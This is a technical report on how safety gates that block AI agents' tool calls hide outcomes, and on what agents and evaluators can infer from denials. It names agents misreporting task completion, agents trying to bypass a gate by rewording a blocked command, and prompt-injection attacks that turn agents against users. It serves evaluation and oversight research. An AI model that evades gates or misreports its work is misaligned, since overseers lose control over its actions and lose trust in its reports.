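# Censored actions in agent evaluation: what happens when a safety gate hides the outcome of a blocked action

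## Safety gates and what an agent sees

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run shell commands, edit files or send messages. The model itself only writes text, so to act it writes a request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out. Many agent systems check each call before it runs and stop those that look dangerous. A stopped call leaves a record of the request but no result. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) treats this as censoring, a statistical term for values that can be observed only in part. Neither the agent nor anyone testing it learns what the action would have done.

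### The agent loop

Most agents run the same cycle. The model reads a description of the current situation and proposes an action, software executes the action, and the model reads the result before proposing the next action. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, add that working systems also limit the cycle with controls such as a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout.

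*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agent software on medical tasks, writes one turn of the cycle as three operations:

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The full state at step $t$, $s_t$, includes the files, the history and the remaining budget. The surrounding software selects a context $c_t$ from that state, and the model $\pi$ produces an action $a_t$ given the context. The software then executes the action, which yields an observation $o_t$ and a new state.

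The model's choice depends on $c_t$ and nothing else in the state. A person who deletes a folder can see it disappear from the screen, and may hear from a colleague the next morning that something broke. An agent learns what its action did almost entirely from the returned text (sometimes an image), which it interprets using general knowledge from training about what such commands usually do. It can use another step to run a command that checks, but the result comes back the same way.

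### Harness and gate

The harness is the software around a model that shows it observations, runs its tool calls and returns their results. Some researchers call it a "scaffold." Yi and Song divide a harness into five parts: the observations it shows, the actions it makes available, the gating of those actions, the repair step that rewrites the history after a failure, and the log.

A safety gate is the part of the harness that checks a proposed action before it runs and allows, blocks or replaces it. Yi and Song write it as a function $G$ that takes an action $a$ and returns either an action to run or, if the gate blocks the call, the empty symbol, so that $G(a) = \varnothing$. The check can be a person clicking a button, a fixed rule or a second model.

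Evaluation software may have gates built in. One example is Inspect, a framework for testing models published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five decisions an approver can return: approve the call, modify its arguments, reject it, escalate it to another approver, or terminate the run. After a rejection, the model receives a message that the call did not go through, with an explanation.

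### One deletion, four replies

This report uses one invented example throughout. A user asks a coding agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists the largest directories, finds one named `cache_old`, and proposes the command `rm -rf cache_old`, which deletes the directory and its contents without asking for confirmation. The name suggests that nobody needs the directory, but a nightly job might still read from it. The agent might then receive any of four replies.

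| Reply | What the agent reads | Did the command run? |
|---|---|---|
| Success result | "Exit code 0." | Yes |
| Error | "rm: cannot remove 'cache_old/db/index': Permission denied. Exit code 1." | Yes, and it failed at least in part |
| Denial message | "Blocked by policy. The command did not run." | No |
| Nothing at all | | The agent cannot tell |

A success result shows that the command finished and the directory is gone. The agent still doesn't know whether deleting the directory was a good idea, how much space it freed, or whether the nightly job will now crash. But because the deletion happened, it has consequences the agent can look for, such as by running one more command to see the free space.

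An error also shows that the command ran. `rm` removes what it can and reports errors for the rest, so `cache_old` may now be partly deleted. The sensible next step is to check what remains. The message also gives a cause, file permissions, which the agent can investigate on the server.

An agent can learn from a denial message that this call did not change the disk, but not whether the deletion would have worked, how much space it would have freed, or whether the nightly job would have broken. Listing the directory again does not help, because the deletion never happened. If `cache_old` really was junk, the gate made a false block, meaning that it stopped an action that would have done no harm. The agent sees the same message whether or not the block was false.

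After a bare denial, which shows only that the call did not run, the agent also has to guess what triggered the gate. Anthropic documents a similar gate for Claude Code, its coding agent. A short script checks each deletion command before it runs and returns a denial if the text contains `rm -rf`. In the worked example, the agent tries to delete a directory at `/tmp/build`, and Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The script doesn't inspect the directory, so it would block `rm -rf` on an empty folder or on a company's only backup. A command such as `rm file.txt` would go on to the normal permission checks. From this gate's denial, the agent can infer something about the wording of its command but almost nothing about `cache_old`.

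Denials and errors can also look alike. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a developer returns the content of a result and can flag it as an error. The format has no separate field for a denial, so a gate's message appears in the same field as a server's message, and the agent has to tell the two apart by their wording.

The fourth reply, nothing at all, leaves the agent with the most uncertainty, because the command may have finished, failed, stalled or never started. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a matched case in which the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It ran the task in two harnesses, and in both it sent the image editor GIMP a script without the closing instruction to quit, which left GIMP waiting for input. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on shell commands, so the call never returned and the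 run ended at its 40-minute deadline with no output file. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The model then worked out what it had left out of the script, found that the stalled command had already written the image, checked it and passed the task in 11 minutes. Li and colleagues note that it was partly luck that the image was already there, but a command that never returns may well have taken effect.

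### Belief states and belief reports

An agent's belief state is what it takes to be true about its task at a given step. For the disk-space task, this would include how much space is still needed, whether `cache_old` still exists, why the last call did not work, and what the agent is allowed to do. Researchers can't read these beliefs directly from a language model, so they prompt it for a structured statement of them, called a belief report.

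In Yi and Song's reports, the model gives five things: the state of the task (progress, risk, and whether the situation is recoverable), the type of any failure, the constraints that hold, some numerical forecasts, and the action it recommends next. After the denial in the example, a careful report might give the failure as a policy block, list "no `rm -rf`" as a constraint, and recommend asking the user about `cache_old`. A careless report might state that the directory cannot be deleted or that deleting it is dangerous, though the agent has learned neither. Because a report is only an answer to a question, a separate test is needed to check whether it matches what the agent does next.

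### Why evaluators use gates, and what they then measure

Evaluators put gates in tests for two main reasons, and in both cases the gate is part of what the test measures. The first is to study risky behavior without the harm. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will wipe a database can record the proposed action and block it. The second is realism. Companies ship agents with gates, such as the auto mode that is now the default in Claude Code on most plans, so a test meant to predict how a product behaves has to include the product's gate.

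Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which text planted in outside content was meant to turn an agent against its user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in the Full Access mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 5.83% of the time in its Auto-review mode. The model was the same in both modes, so the lower rate describes the product and should not be credited to the model alone. Anthropic had an interest in how a competitor scored, but that matters less when comparing two modes of the competitor's own product. For Anthropic's own models, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without a gate and never with auto mode, but the rate without a gate was already too low for this difference to show much.

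Other parts of the harness also affect results. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 (57.14%) in the OpenHands harness and 19 (30.16%) in PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 31 (49.21%) in OpenHands and 38 (60.32%) in PI. Which model scored higher therefore depended on the harness.

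Li and colleagues examined 192 failure signals in ten matched pairs of runs. The models initiated 180 of the 192 responses themselves, and a diagnosis or a targeted fix usually worked. The most common difference between the runs was whether the harness had returned the failure as feedback the model could use. This matters for safety gates because a denial message is also a kind of feedback, and it often contains little information.

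The size of harness effects is in dispute. Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so they could not measure how much outcomes vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measures this variation by rerunning the same model in the same harness. The study tested seven models in three harnesses on software repair. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

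Two further studies differ on how much the harness matters. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the harness explains 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 points for the other, Qwen3.8-27B.

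Changing the harness often seems to have little effect on the score and occasionally a large one, depending on the model. Claude's loss of 17 tasks out of 63 is probably real, because Liu and Han's reruns never differed by more than three tasks in 45, although they used a different benchmark. GPT's gain of seven tasks is less certain. All four studies swap whole harnesses, so they don't measure the effect of a gate alone. The Codex comparison comes closer to doing so.

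Whether such effects count as error depends on what a score is for. A company choosing a product wants the score to include the gate's effect, but a researcher comparing models' inclination to delete things has to separate that effect out, and the gate has removed the outcomes that would help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably current benchmarks rank agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

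When a gate blocks the deletion of `cache_old`, three questions follow. The first is what the agent comes to believe. It might conclude that the directory matters, that the command is forbidden, or only that this call did not run. The second is what the agent does next, since it could ask the user, look for space elsewhere, or try the same deletion with a differently worded command. The third is what the evaluator can still infer about the harm the agent would have done, from a log that records the proposed deletion but no result.

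## What counts as a censored action

An action is censored when a model proposes it, a gate stops it before any part of it runs, and the log records the proposal but no result. The blocked `rm -rf cache_old` in the disk-space example is a censored action.

### The gate as a function

In Yi and Song's notation, the gate $G_H$ of a harness $H$ returns either an action to run or, for a block, the empty symbol $\varnothing$. Their reference point is a "raw" harness, whose gate returns every action unchanged. Let $Y^*_t$ be the outcome that the proposed action $a_t$ would have if it ran in the current state. The outcome on record, $Y_t$, is then

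$$Y_t = \begin{cases} Y^*_t & \text{if } G_H(a_t) = a_t \\ \text{missing} & \text{if } G_H(a_t) = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

In this notation the gate's decision depends only on the action, but many gates also use other information. The hand-written gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also read the current state of a database, so they can allow a call and later reject an identical one because a record has changed. A block therefore applies to an action at a particular moment.

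*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a gate with three possible decisions: allow, block, or $\text{sub}(a')$, which runs a different action $a'$ in place of the proposed one. The gate bases each decision on the new proposal, the scores of one or more classifiers, and the history of actions that took effect. A block enters the record as a no-op, an action with no external effect, and the history omits it because, in Ray's words, "blocks leave no effect to condition on." If the gate blocks an agent's first four proposals to delete `cache_old` and nothing else happens in between, it judges the fifth proposal against the same history as the first.

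That is a fair description of the disk, but the agent has read four denials by then. Ray acknowledges that the no-op model leaves out delays, retries and whatever the agent sees or remembers of a block. When these change what the agent proposes later, Ray uses a second model, in which the next state, including the agent's memory, depends on whether the gate allowed or blocked the call. Yi and Song similarly update the agent's belief on the fact that the call was blocked, without inventing an outcome for it.

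### Yi and Song's censoring event

Yi and Song also define a "censoring event," which compares two harnesses. Let $A_t^{\text{raw}}$ be the action that the model recommends at step $t$ under the raw harness, and $A_t^{H}$ the action it recommends under a gated harness $H$. Censoring occurs at step $t$ when

$$G_{\text{raw}}(A_t^{\text{raw}}) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad G_H(A_t^{H}) = \varnothing$$

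The first condition is redundant because it holds at every step, since the raw gate blocks nothing. The only remaining requirement is that the gated harness blocked something.

A more serious problem is that the two recommended actions may differ. Suppose the model recommends `du -sh cache_old`, which only measures the directory, under the raw harness, but recommends `rm -rf cache_old` under the gated harness, and the gate blocks it. The definition counts this as a censoring event, although neither harness ran the deletion. Any difference in the model's next beliefs between the harnesses may come partly from the different recommendations.

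Yi and Song hold the task, the model, the starting record and the random seed fixed. But the harness influences even the first belief they elicit, which includes the recommended action, so the recommendations can differ before the gate blocks anything. The later steps are the model's forecasts, and no harness runs a new action, so "admitted" means only that the gate would have let the action through.

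A stricter definition would use the same action $a$ in the same state, with $G_{\text{raw}}(a) = a$ and $G_H(a) = \varnothing$. An experimenter could arrange this by copying the environment when the agent proposes the action, then running the call in one copy and blocking it in the other. Yi and Song's Definition 9 allows this comparison but does not require it. Their definition is adequate for marking steps where a gate intervened, but too loose for attributing later events to the block.

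### Failures, refusals and other ways to get no result

A command that ran and failed is not censored, because the failure is a real outcome. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) uses test scenarios that vary separately whether an action could run and whether policy permits it. Its main condition uses actions that could run but that policy forbids. A failure is evidence about whether an action can run, while a block is evidence about whether the gate permits it. If a gate blocks a command that would have failed anyway, the command is still censored, and its missing outcome is an error message.

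Some harnesses narrow this overlap. In UK AISI's Inspect, a call with invalid arguments normally fails before any approver sees it, so a rejection by an approver at least implies that the call was well formed.

When a model refuses, it proposes no action, so there is nothing to censor. But a stop by a vendor's safety filter can look like a refusal in the logs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, found ten runs that such a filter had ended, nine of them at the agent's first model call, before any tool ran. Anthropic's interface reports such a stop with the reason "refusal" and no content, so an evaluator who reads only that label could mistake the filter's decision for the model's. The mistake would have mattered little in this benchmark, because removing the blocked runs changed no model's safety rank.

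Masking removes an action from the available options before the model chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "preemptive shield" that computes the safe actions at each step and gives the agent only those. This is equivalent to putting the agent in a different environment without the unsafe actions. If a harness offers no way to delete files, the log can't show whether the agent would have tried to delete `cache_old`. A gate that blocks the attempt preserves that information, which is one reason for an evaluator to prefer a gate to masking.

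A call waiting for approval has no outcome yet. If a person approves a deletion an hour after the agent proposes it, the server may have changed, so the result may differ from what an immediate deletion would have done. If nobody answers before the run ends, the call becomes censored.

Harnesses also differ in what the agent learns after a block. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* return a structured message in place of the tool result, and the agent can make a new plan. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a blocked proposal ends the run. The action is still censored for the evaluator in the second case, but the agent forms no later beliefs to study.

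A gate that silently drops a blocked action lets the agent keep running without notifying it of the block. AgentWarden, the system in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), removes blocked calls from the model's response and notifies the agent. Without this notice, AgentWarden's audit log would still record a censored action, but the agent would receive no information about whether its command had run.

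A call's outcome can be hidden even when no approver rejected that call. When an agent runs its own tool loop and connects to Inspect through a bridge, one rejection discards every tool call in the same model response. If the model proposes `df -h`, which only reports free space, together with `rm -rf cache_old`, and an approver rejects the deletion, neither call runs. The log may still show an approval for `df -h`, because Inspect checks the calls in order. According to UK AISI's documentation, an approval for such an agent records permission, not execution, so an evaluator who counts approved calls as executed will overcount the calls that ran.

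### Censoring, truncation and missing data

Statisticians use "censored" more narrowly. *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* defines an observation as right-censored at $c$ when its exact value is unknown but is at least $c$. Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, discuss psychology experiments in which participants have a fraction of a second to tell a weapon from a harmless object. If the deadline is 850 milliseconds and someone has not answered by then, the researchers know that the answer would have taken longer. They can use this bound by including a factor of $1 - F(U)$ in the likelihood for each late trial, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of answer times and $U$ is the deadline.

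In strict right-censoring, the hidden value is known to be at least some minimum. This happens in agent logs with timeouts. When a harness kills a command after 300 seconds, the command's full running time is at least 300 seconds. When a gate blocks a deletion, the log gives no such minimum for the damage the deletion would have done, which might have been zero.

Henrich and Klauer call data truncated when cases outside a range leave no trace in the analysis, not even a count. *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring* concludes that a truncated observation therefore provides less information than a censored one. Masking resembles truncation because nobody can count the deletions that an agent would have proposed, whereas a gate that logs its blocks records how many it stopped.

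The closest statistical match for a blocked action is a value that is "missing not at random." Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026), in *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, give the formal definitions. Let $V$ be all the data, observed or not, and let $R$ be the pattern of which values are observed. The data are missing at random if

$$P(R = r \mid V = v) = P(R = r \mid V = v^*)$$

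for any $v$ and $v^*$ that agree on the observed values. In words, once the observed data are fixed, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If the equation fails, the data are missing not at random. The observed data cannot settle which case holds, because checking would require the missing values.

Gates block actions based on how risky they look. If apparent risk is even weakly correlated with real harm, the blocked actions would have done more harm on average than the ones that ran, so the missing outcomes differ systematically from the recorded ones. Researchers who study human decisions call a similar situation the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant reoffends after release only if a judge grants release.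 The paper's formula for the observed label has the same form as the one for $Y_t$ above, with the judge's decision in place of the gate's. The labels are missing not at random when the judge relied on information that the dataset leaves out.

Whether a gate meets the strict definition depends on what information it used and whether the log recorded it. Suppose a human approver blocks the deletion of `cache_old` because she remembers that a nightly job reads from it. Her memory is not in the log and bears directly on the harm, so the outcome is missing not at random. With Anthropic's `rm -rf` script, the block depends only on the command's text, which is in the log, so the outcome is formally missing at random.

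This doesn't help the evaluator much, because the script blocks every `rm -rf` command and leaves no results to learn from. Chen and colleagues list a separate condition, overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting through. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition rarely holds in practice, since the cases that people find easiest to reject never appear among the labeled ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both missingness at random and overlap to recover a single answer, and gives only partial answers where the decision-maker saw more than the data contain.

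Some blocks have nothing to do with risk. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* also blocks when its checker crashes or times out, whereas the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through if they crash. Outcomes lost to a crashed checker are probably close to missing at random, so the reason for each block is worth logging.

The bail comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues treat defendants as independent cases, whereas blocking one step of an agent's run can change what the agent proposes next.

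### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent proposes running a script, `clean.sh`, that empties a temporary folder and then deletes `cache_old`. The gate allows the script, but a sandbox stops it from deleting `cache_old` during execution. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a system for grouping an agent's actions into transactions, distinguishes gates, which act when the agent calls a tool, from confinement, which acts during execution. If each tool call counts as one action, the script is an executed action that partly failed, and the agent can check that the temporary folder is empty. If each operation counts as one action, the deletion of `cache_old` is censored.

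Counting tool calls and counting the operations inside a script are both defensible, but the log may support only one of them. According to UK AISI's documentation, in the code mode of OpenAI's Codex the model proposes only the call that runs its script, so no approval policy reviews the tool calls that the script makes. Counting tool calls is the practical default, provided the evaluator remembers that an "executed" script may contain operations that never ran.

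A gate might instead rewrite `rm -rf cache_old` into a command that moves the directory to a trash folder on the same disk. An evaluator should count the deletion's outcome as missing, as if the gate had blocked it, but the agent receives a real result from an action it did not request. If the harness doesn't disclose the change, the agent will probably read "Exit code 0" as confirmation that it deleted the directory, and then find that the free space has not changed. This is substitution, Ray's $\text{sub}(a')$, and it is best kept separate from censoring because the agent has a result that can mislead it. Inspect's logs keep both the proposed call and the modified one, so an evaluator can distinguish substitution from censoring.

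The last case comes from a real test in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which turns written company policies into gates and tests them on simulated customer service. One airline rule requires the customer's explicit yes before any change to the booking database, and each yes covers one attempt. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's call failed on a data-format error. The agent retried the same booking without asking again, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation.

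The first attempt is an executed action that failed, and the second is a censored action, even though both aimed at the same booking. The first attempt's format error doesn't settle how the retry would have ended, since the retry might have hit the same error or, if the agent had corrected the format, booked the flight. The gate blocked the retry because it required another yes from the customer, not because of a problem with the booking itself. Yu and colleagues defend this rule because an agent's retries can drift away from what the customer approved. The rule is reasonable, but it may have produced a false block here, and the log doesn't record enough to tell.

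The agent told the customer that a "system restriction" prevented the booking and transferred the conversation to a human, with a summary that named the rule. It did not ask the customer to confirm again. The agent had received both the format error and the denial as tool errors, but only the format error gave any information about whether the booking could go through.

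## Evidence from a block and evidence from a result

A command's result is evidence about the environment, while a denial is primarily evidence about the gate. A denial is also evidence about the directory or the nightly job, but only to the extent that the gate's decision depended on facts the agent lacks.

### How far a block should move the agent

Suppose that before proposing `rm -rf cache_old`, the agent gives a probability of 0.7 that the deletion is harmless. One possible gate inspects the directory and checks which programs use it. It blocks 90% of harmful deletions and 30% of harmless ones. In Ray's terms, it has a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-block rate of 0.3. After a block, Bayes' rule gives

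$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.21}{0.48} \approx 0.44$$

The agent should now think the deletion slightly more likely to be harmful than not. The shift is modest because the gate, which catches nine in ten harmful deletions, also blocks many harmless ones, and harmless ones were more common to begin with. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two block rates. Here the gate is three times as likely to block a harmful deletion as a harmless one, so a block triples the odds of harm, from 3:7 to 9:7.

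A gate could instead match only the command's text, as Anthropic's `rm -rf` script does. Such a gate blocks harmful and harmless deletions at the same rate, so a block leaves the probability at 0.7.

Running the command would leave little doubt about whether the deletion was harmless, though the exit code alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent can check the next morning whether the nightly job failed, and this check is right 99% of the time. If the check shows that the job ran normally, the probability that the deletion was harmless rises from 0.7 to above 0.99. If it shows that the job failed, the probability drops to about 0.02. But running the command to find out may break the job.

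An agent can easily overcount repeated denials. If it proposes the same deletion three times and treats the inspecting gate's three blocks as independent evidence, its estimate falls to 0.08. But a gate that applies a fixed rule to unchanged facts will make the same decision each time, so the second and third denials add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 0.44. If the gate uses a language model, its decisions may vary from call to call, and a repeated denial then adds a little evidence.

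Database privacy has a similar problem. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that refuses any query whose answer would reveal a secret value. Someone asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. Answering would reveal a secret only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals all three. A refusal leaks nothing about the data if the person asking could have predicted the refusal from the earlier questions and answers. A text-matching gate meets this condition because an agent that knew the rule could apply it to its own command, but a gate that reads files the agent has not seen does not meet it.

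### When the agent does not know which gate it faces

A bare denial doesn't identify the gate that issued it, and the same words from different gates can support different conclusions. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names B. If the jailer chooses at random when both B and C are to die, A's chance of execution is still 2/3. If the jailer names B whenever B is to die, A's chance falls to 1/2. To draw the right conclusion, A has to know what the jailer would have said in each case.

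Grünwald and Halpern also say that a recipient can ignore how the sender chose the message only if every state the message leaves open is equally likely to produce it. A bare denial leaves open every possible state of `cache_old`, so the agent can keep its 0.7 only if the gate is equally likely to block the action in each one.

An agent that doesn't know the gate's type has to average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks the two gates equally likely beforehand, and that the text-matching gate blocks every `rm -rf`. Then

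$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{0.7 \times (0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1)}{0.74} = \frac{0.455}{0.74} \approx 0.61$$

where 0.74 is the overall chance of a block. A simple average of 0.44 and 0.7 would give 0.57, which is too low. The block is also evidence about the gate, since the text-matching gate always blocks this command and the inspecting gate does so only 48% of the time. The weight on the text-matching gate should therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.68.

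If the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the two gates, it can conclude only that the probability is between 0.44 and 0.7. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops update rules for problems like this, where the recipient does not know how the message is selected.

Some real gates are closer to the text-matching case than their sophistication suggests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that checks tool calls against formally verified rules. On one set of test tasks, it would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of episodes with an attack and in 76.2% of benign episodes. If half of all episodes contained an attack, learning that the gate had stopped at least one call in an episode would lower the probability of an attack from 50% to 49%. These episode-level rates don't show how well the gate sorts individual calls. But the gate also blocks any call whose effects it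 cannot determine, and the paper includes general shell commands among its examples of such calls. If the gate denied `rm -rf cache_old` for that reason, the denial would provide no evidence about the directory.

A human approver may be at the other extreme. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI assistant who want the same outcome, have observed different things, and decide together whether the assistant should act. If the approver knows the server well and rarely objects without a reason, a rejection is strong evidence of harm, perhaps much stronger than a block from the inspecting gate. A rejection late on a Friday is almost no evidence if the approver rejects everything at that time.

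### Four ways to misread a block

After a block, the agent is still uncertain what the deletion would have done, but it can be fairly sure that the call changed nothing and that it does not currently have permission to make the call. Several tempting interpretations of a block are wrong about one of these points.

| What the agent concludes | What is wrong with it | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
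| The command failed | The command never started, so there is no fault to repair | Change file permissions and try again |
| The command succeeded | The directory is still there | Report the space as free and move on |
| The deletion was certainly dangerous | The probability of harm is 0.56 at most in the example | Tell the user that the directory is vital, and never ask about it |
| Freeing disk space is forbidden | The gate ruled on one call | Abandon the task, though old logs could go |

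An agent that treats a block as a failed command makes the least serious mistake about the state of the disk, since nothing changed in either case. But the agent may then try to fix the command, which could mean bypassing the gate. Experiments on the wording of denials are relevant to how often agents do this.

An experiment with false tool results gives some idea of how much the second error can reduce task completion. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents just after they had written to a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers then set the database to its state before or after the write, and independently set the tool's reply to report success or failure. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from there. When the write was absent, they completed 45% of tasks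 after a reply that nothing had changed, and 28% after a reply reporting success. The first condition resembles a block that the agent recognizes, and the second resembles a block that it mistakes for a success. Some of the 17-point gap may come from other differences between the replies, because the success message sometimes included details such as an email's identifier.

Agents also make this kind of mistake when nobody has planted a false reply. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers the same set of tasks and found that, among agent designs that signal completion explicitly, the agent reported completion in 75.8% of failures when the database showed otherwise. Those failures did not come from blocks, so they show only that agents often believe an action took effect when it did not.

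The reverse mistake, believing that a call didn't run when it did, leads to duplicates. When Pakhomov and colleagues left the write in place but reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same record again in 51% of runs where the original step had added a record. When they truthfully reported success, it did so in 4%.

A high probability that an action is harmless also doesn't give the agent permission to take it. If the agent works out that a text-matching gate blocked it, it is right to keep its estimate at 0.7. That estimate is a good reason to ask the user, but it doesn't entitle the agent to delete the directory with a command the gate fails to recognize.

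### Why a false block tends to last

If the gate wrongly allows a harmful deletion, the nightly job crashes and someone notices. When the gate blocks a deletion, nothing happens whether the deletion was harmful or not, so the outcome doesn't show whether the block was correct.

Suppose the agent proposes a deletion only while it thinks the deletion is more likely harmless than not. After the inspecting gate blocks it, the agent puts the probability that the deletion is harmless at 0.44, so it stops proposing it. It then gets no results that could change this estimate, even though the directory is junk in 44% of such cases. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion is harmless is likely to find out the first time the command runs. Over many tasks, the mistakes that remain uncorrected will therefore tend to be overcautious ones.

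The belief can also persist after the run. If the agent writes "`cache_old` cannot be deleted" in a note for a later session, the next agent sees the conclusion without the denial it was based on, so it can't tell how weak the evidence was.

*DreamLedger* (2026) provides rare evidence of what would have happened if a gate had allowed the actions it denied, though its gate screens an agent's planned actions for reliability, not safety. The experimenters randomly ran some of the candidate actions that the gate would have denied. Under normal conditions and at two of the gate's settings, 31% to 34% of these failed, compared with 17% to 21% of the candidates it allowed. The gate was picking out worse candidates, but about two thirds of those it denied would have worked, which nobody would have known without the random runs. When part of the system was working badly, 50% to 77% of the denied candidates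 failed, so a denial alone didn't show how likely a candidate was to fail. Experimenters can't safely run denied actions at random when one might wipe a server.

The agent can still look for indirect evidence, for example by running a read-only search of the server's job schedule for `cache_old`. Suppose finding no mention is five times as likely if the deletion is harmless than if it is harmful. If the search finds none, the probability that the deletion is harmless rises from 0.44 to 0.80, and the agent has evidence to show the user. A false block can therefore be corrected, but this takes a deliberate check, whereas running a command often produces the correcting evidence by itself.

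### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

So far the agent has updated only on the denial. The transcript also contains the proposal, which a language model might treat as evidence too.

Observing something and causing it can provide different evidence. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. The reward was at the left or right end, and the type of floor always matched its position. In ordinary runs, the agent went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left, so it seemed to be following the reward. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, the figure fell to 53.6%, which showed that the agent had been following the floor. In causal inference notation, the first figure is a conditional probability, $P(\text{left} \mid \text{reward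 left})$, and the second is the effect of an intervention, $P(\text{left} \mid do(\text{reward left}))$.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this distinction to models that predict sequences and then act on their predictions. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model never sees what the expert knows, but when it watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there.

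Now the model has to choose for itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have become just as certain of box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action $a$ as an intervention. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $o$ is what the model observes afterward, the two ways of updating are

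$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an informed expert would have chosen that action. The paper states that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling task with five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three sample runs of twenty pulls, the model that treated its own pulls as interventions always settled on the best arm, while the model that treated them as evidence did so once. In another run, the second model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of its twenty pulls won.

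Losing didn't help because the deluded model also counts its own pull of arm 3 as evidence. To the model, that pull is six times as likely if arm 3 is the best (60% against 10%), and a loss is only a third as likely (25% against 75%). Six times a third is two, so each losing pull of arm 3 doubles the model's odds that arm 3 is the best.

### A proposal with no effect

Suppose a gate blocked each pull in that task, whichever arm was best. With no loss to count against arm 3, the deluded model would multiply the odds by six after every blocked attempt, so a block would distort its beliefs more than a loss would.

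The same can happen with `cache_old`. Suppose that in a model's training text, administrators type the deletion command in 90% of cases where deletion is harmless and 10% of cases where it is harmful, because they have usually checked. If the model treats its own proposed command as if an administrator had typed it, its probability that deletion is harmless rises from 0.7 to 0.95. A block from the inspecting gate then lowers this to 0.88, but the correct probability is 0.44.

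An intervention $do(a)$ gives the agent no evidence about the past, but it does change the future. For example, opening a box reveals what is inside. A blocked deletion, however, changes nothing on the disk, and the agent has only submitted a proposal and observed a denial. In the second formula, $a$ should therefore stand for submitting the proposal and $o$ for the denial message. With these definitions, the formula gives the same calculation that led to 0.44.

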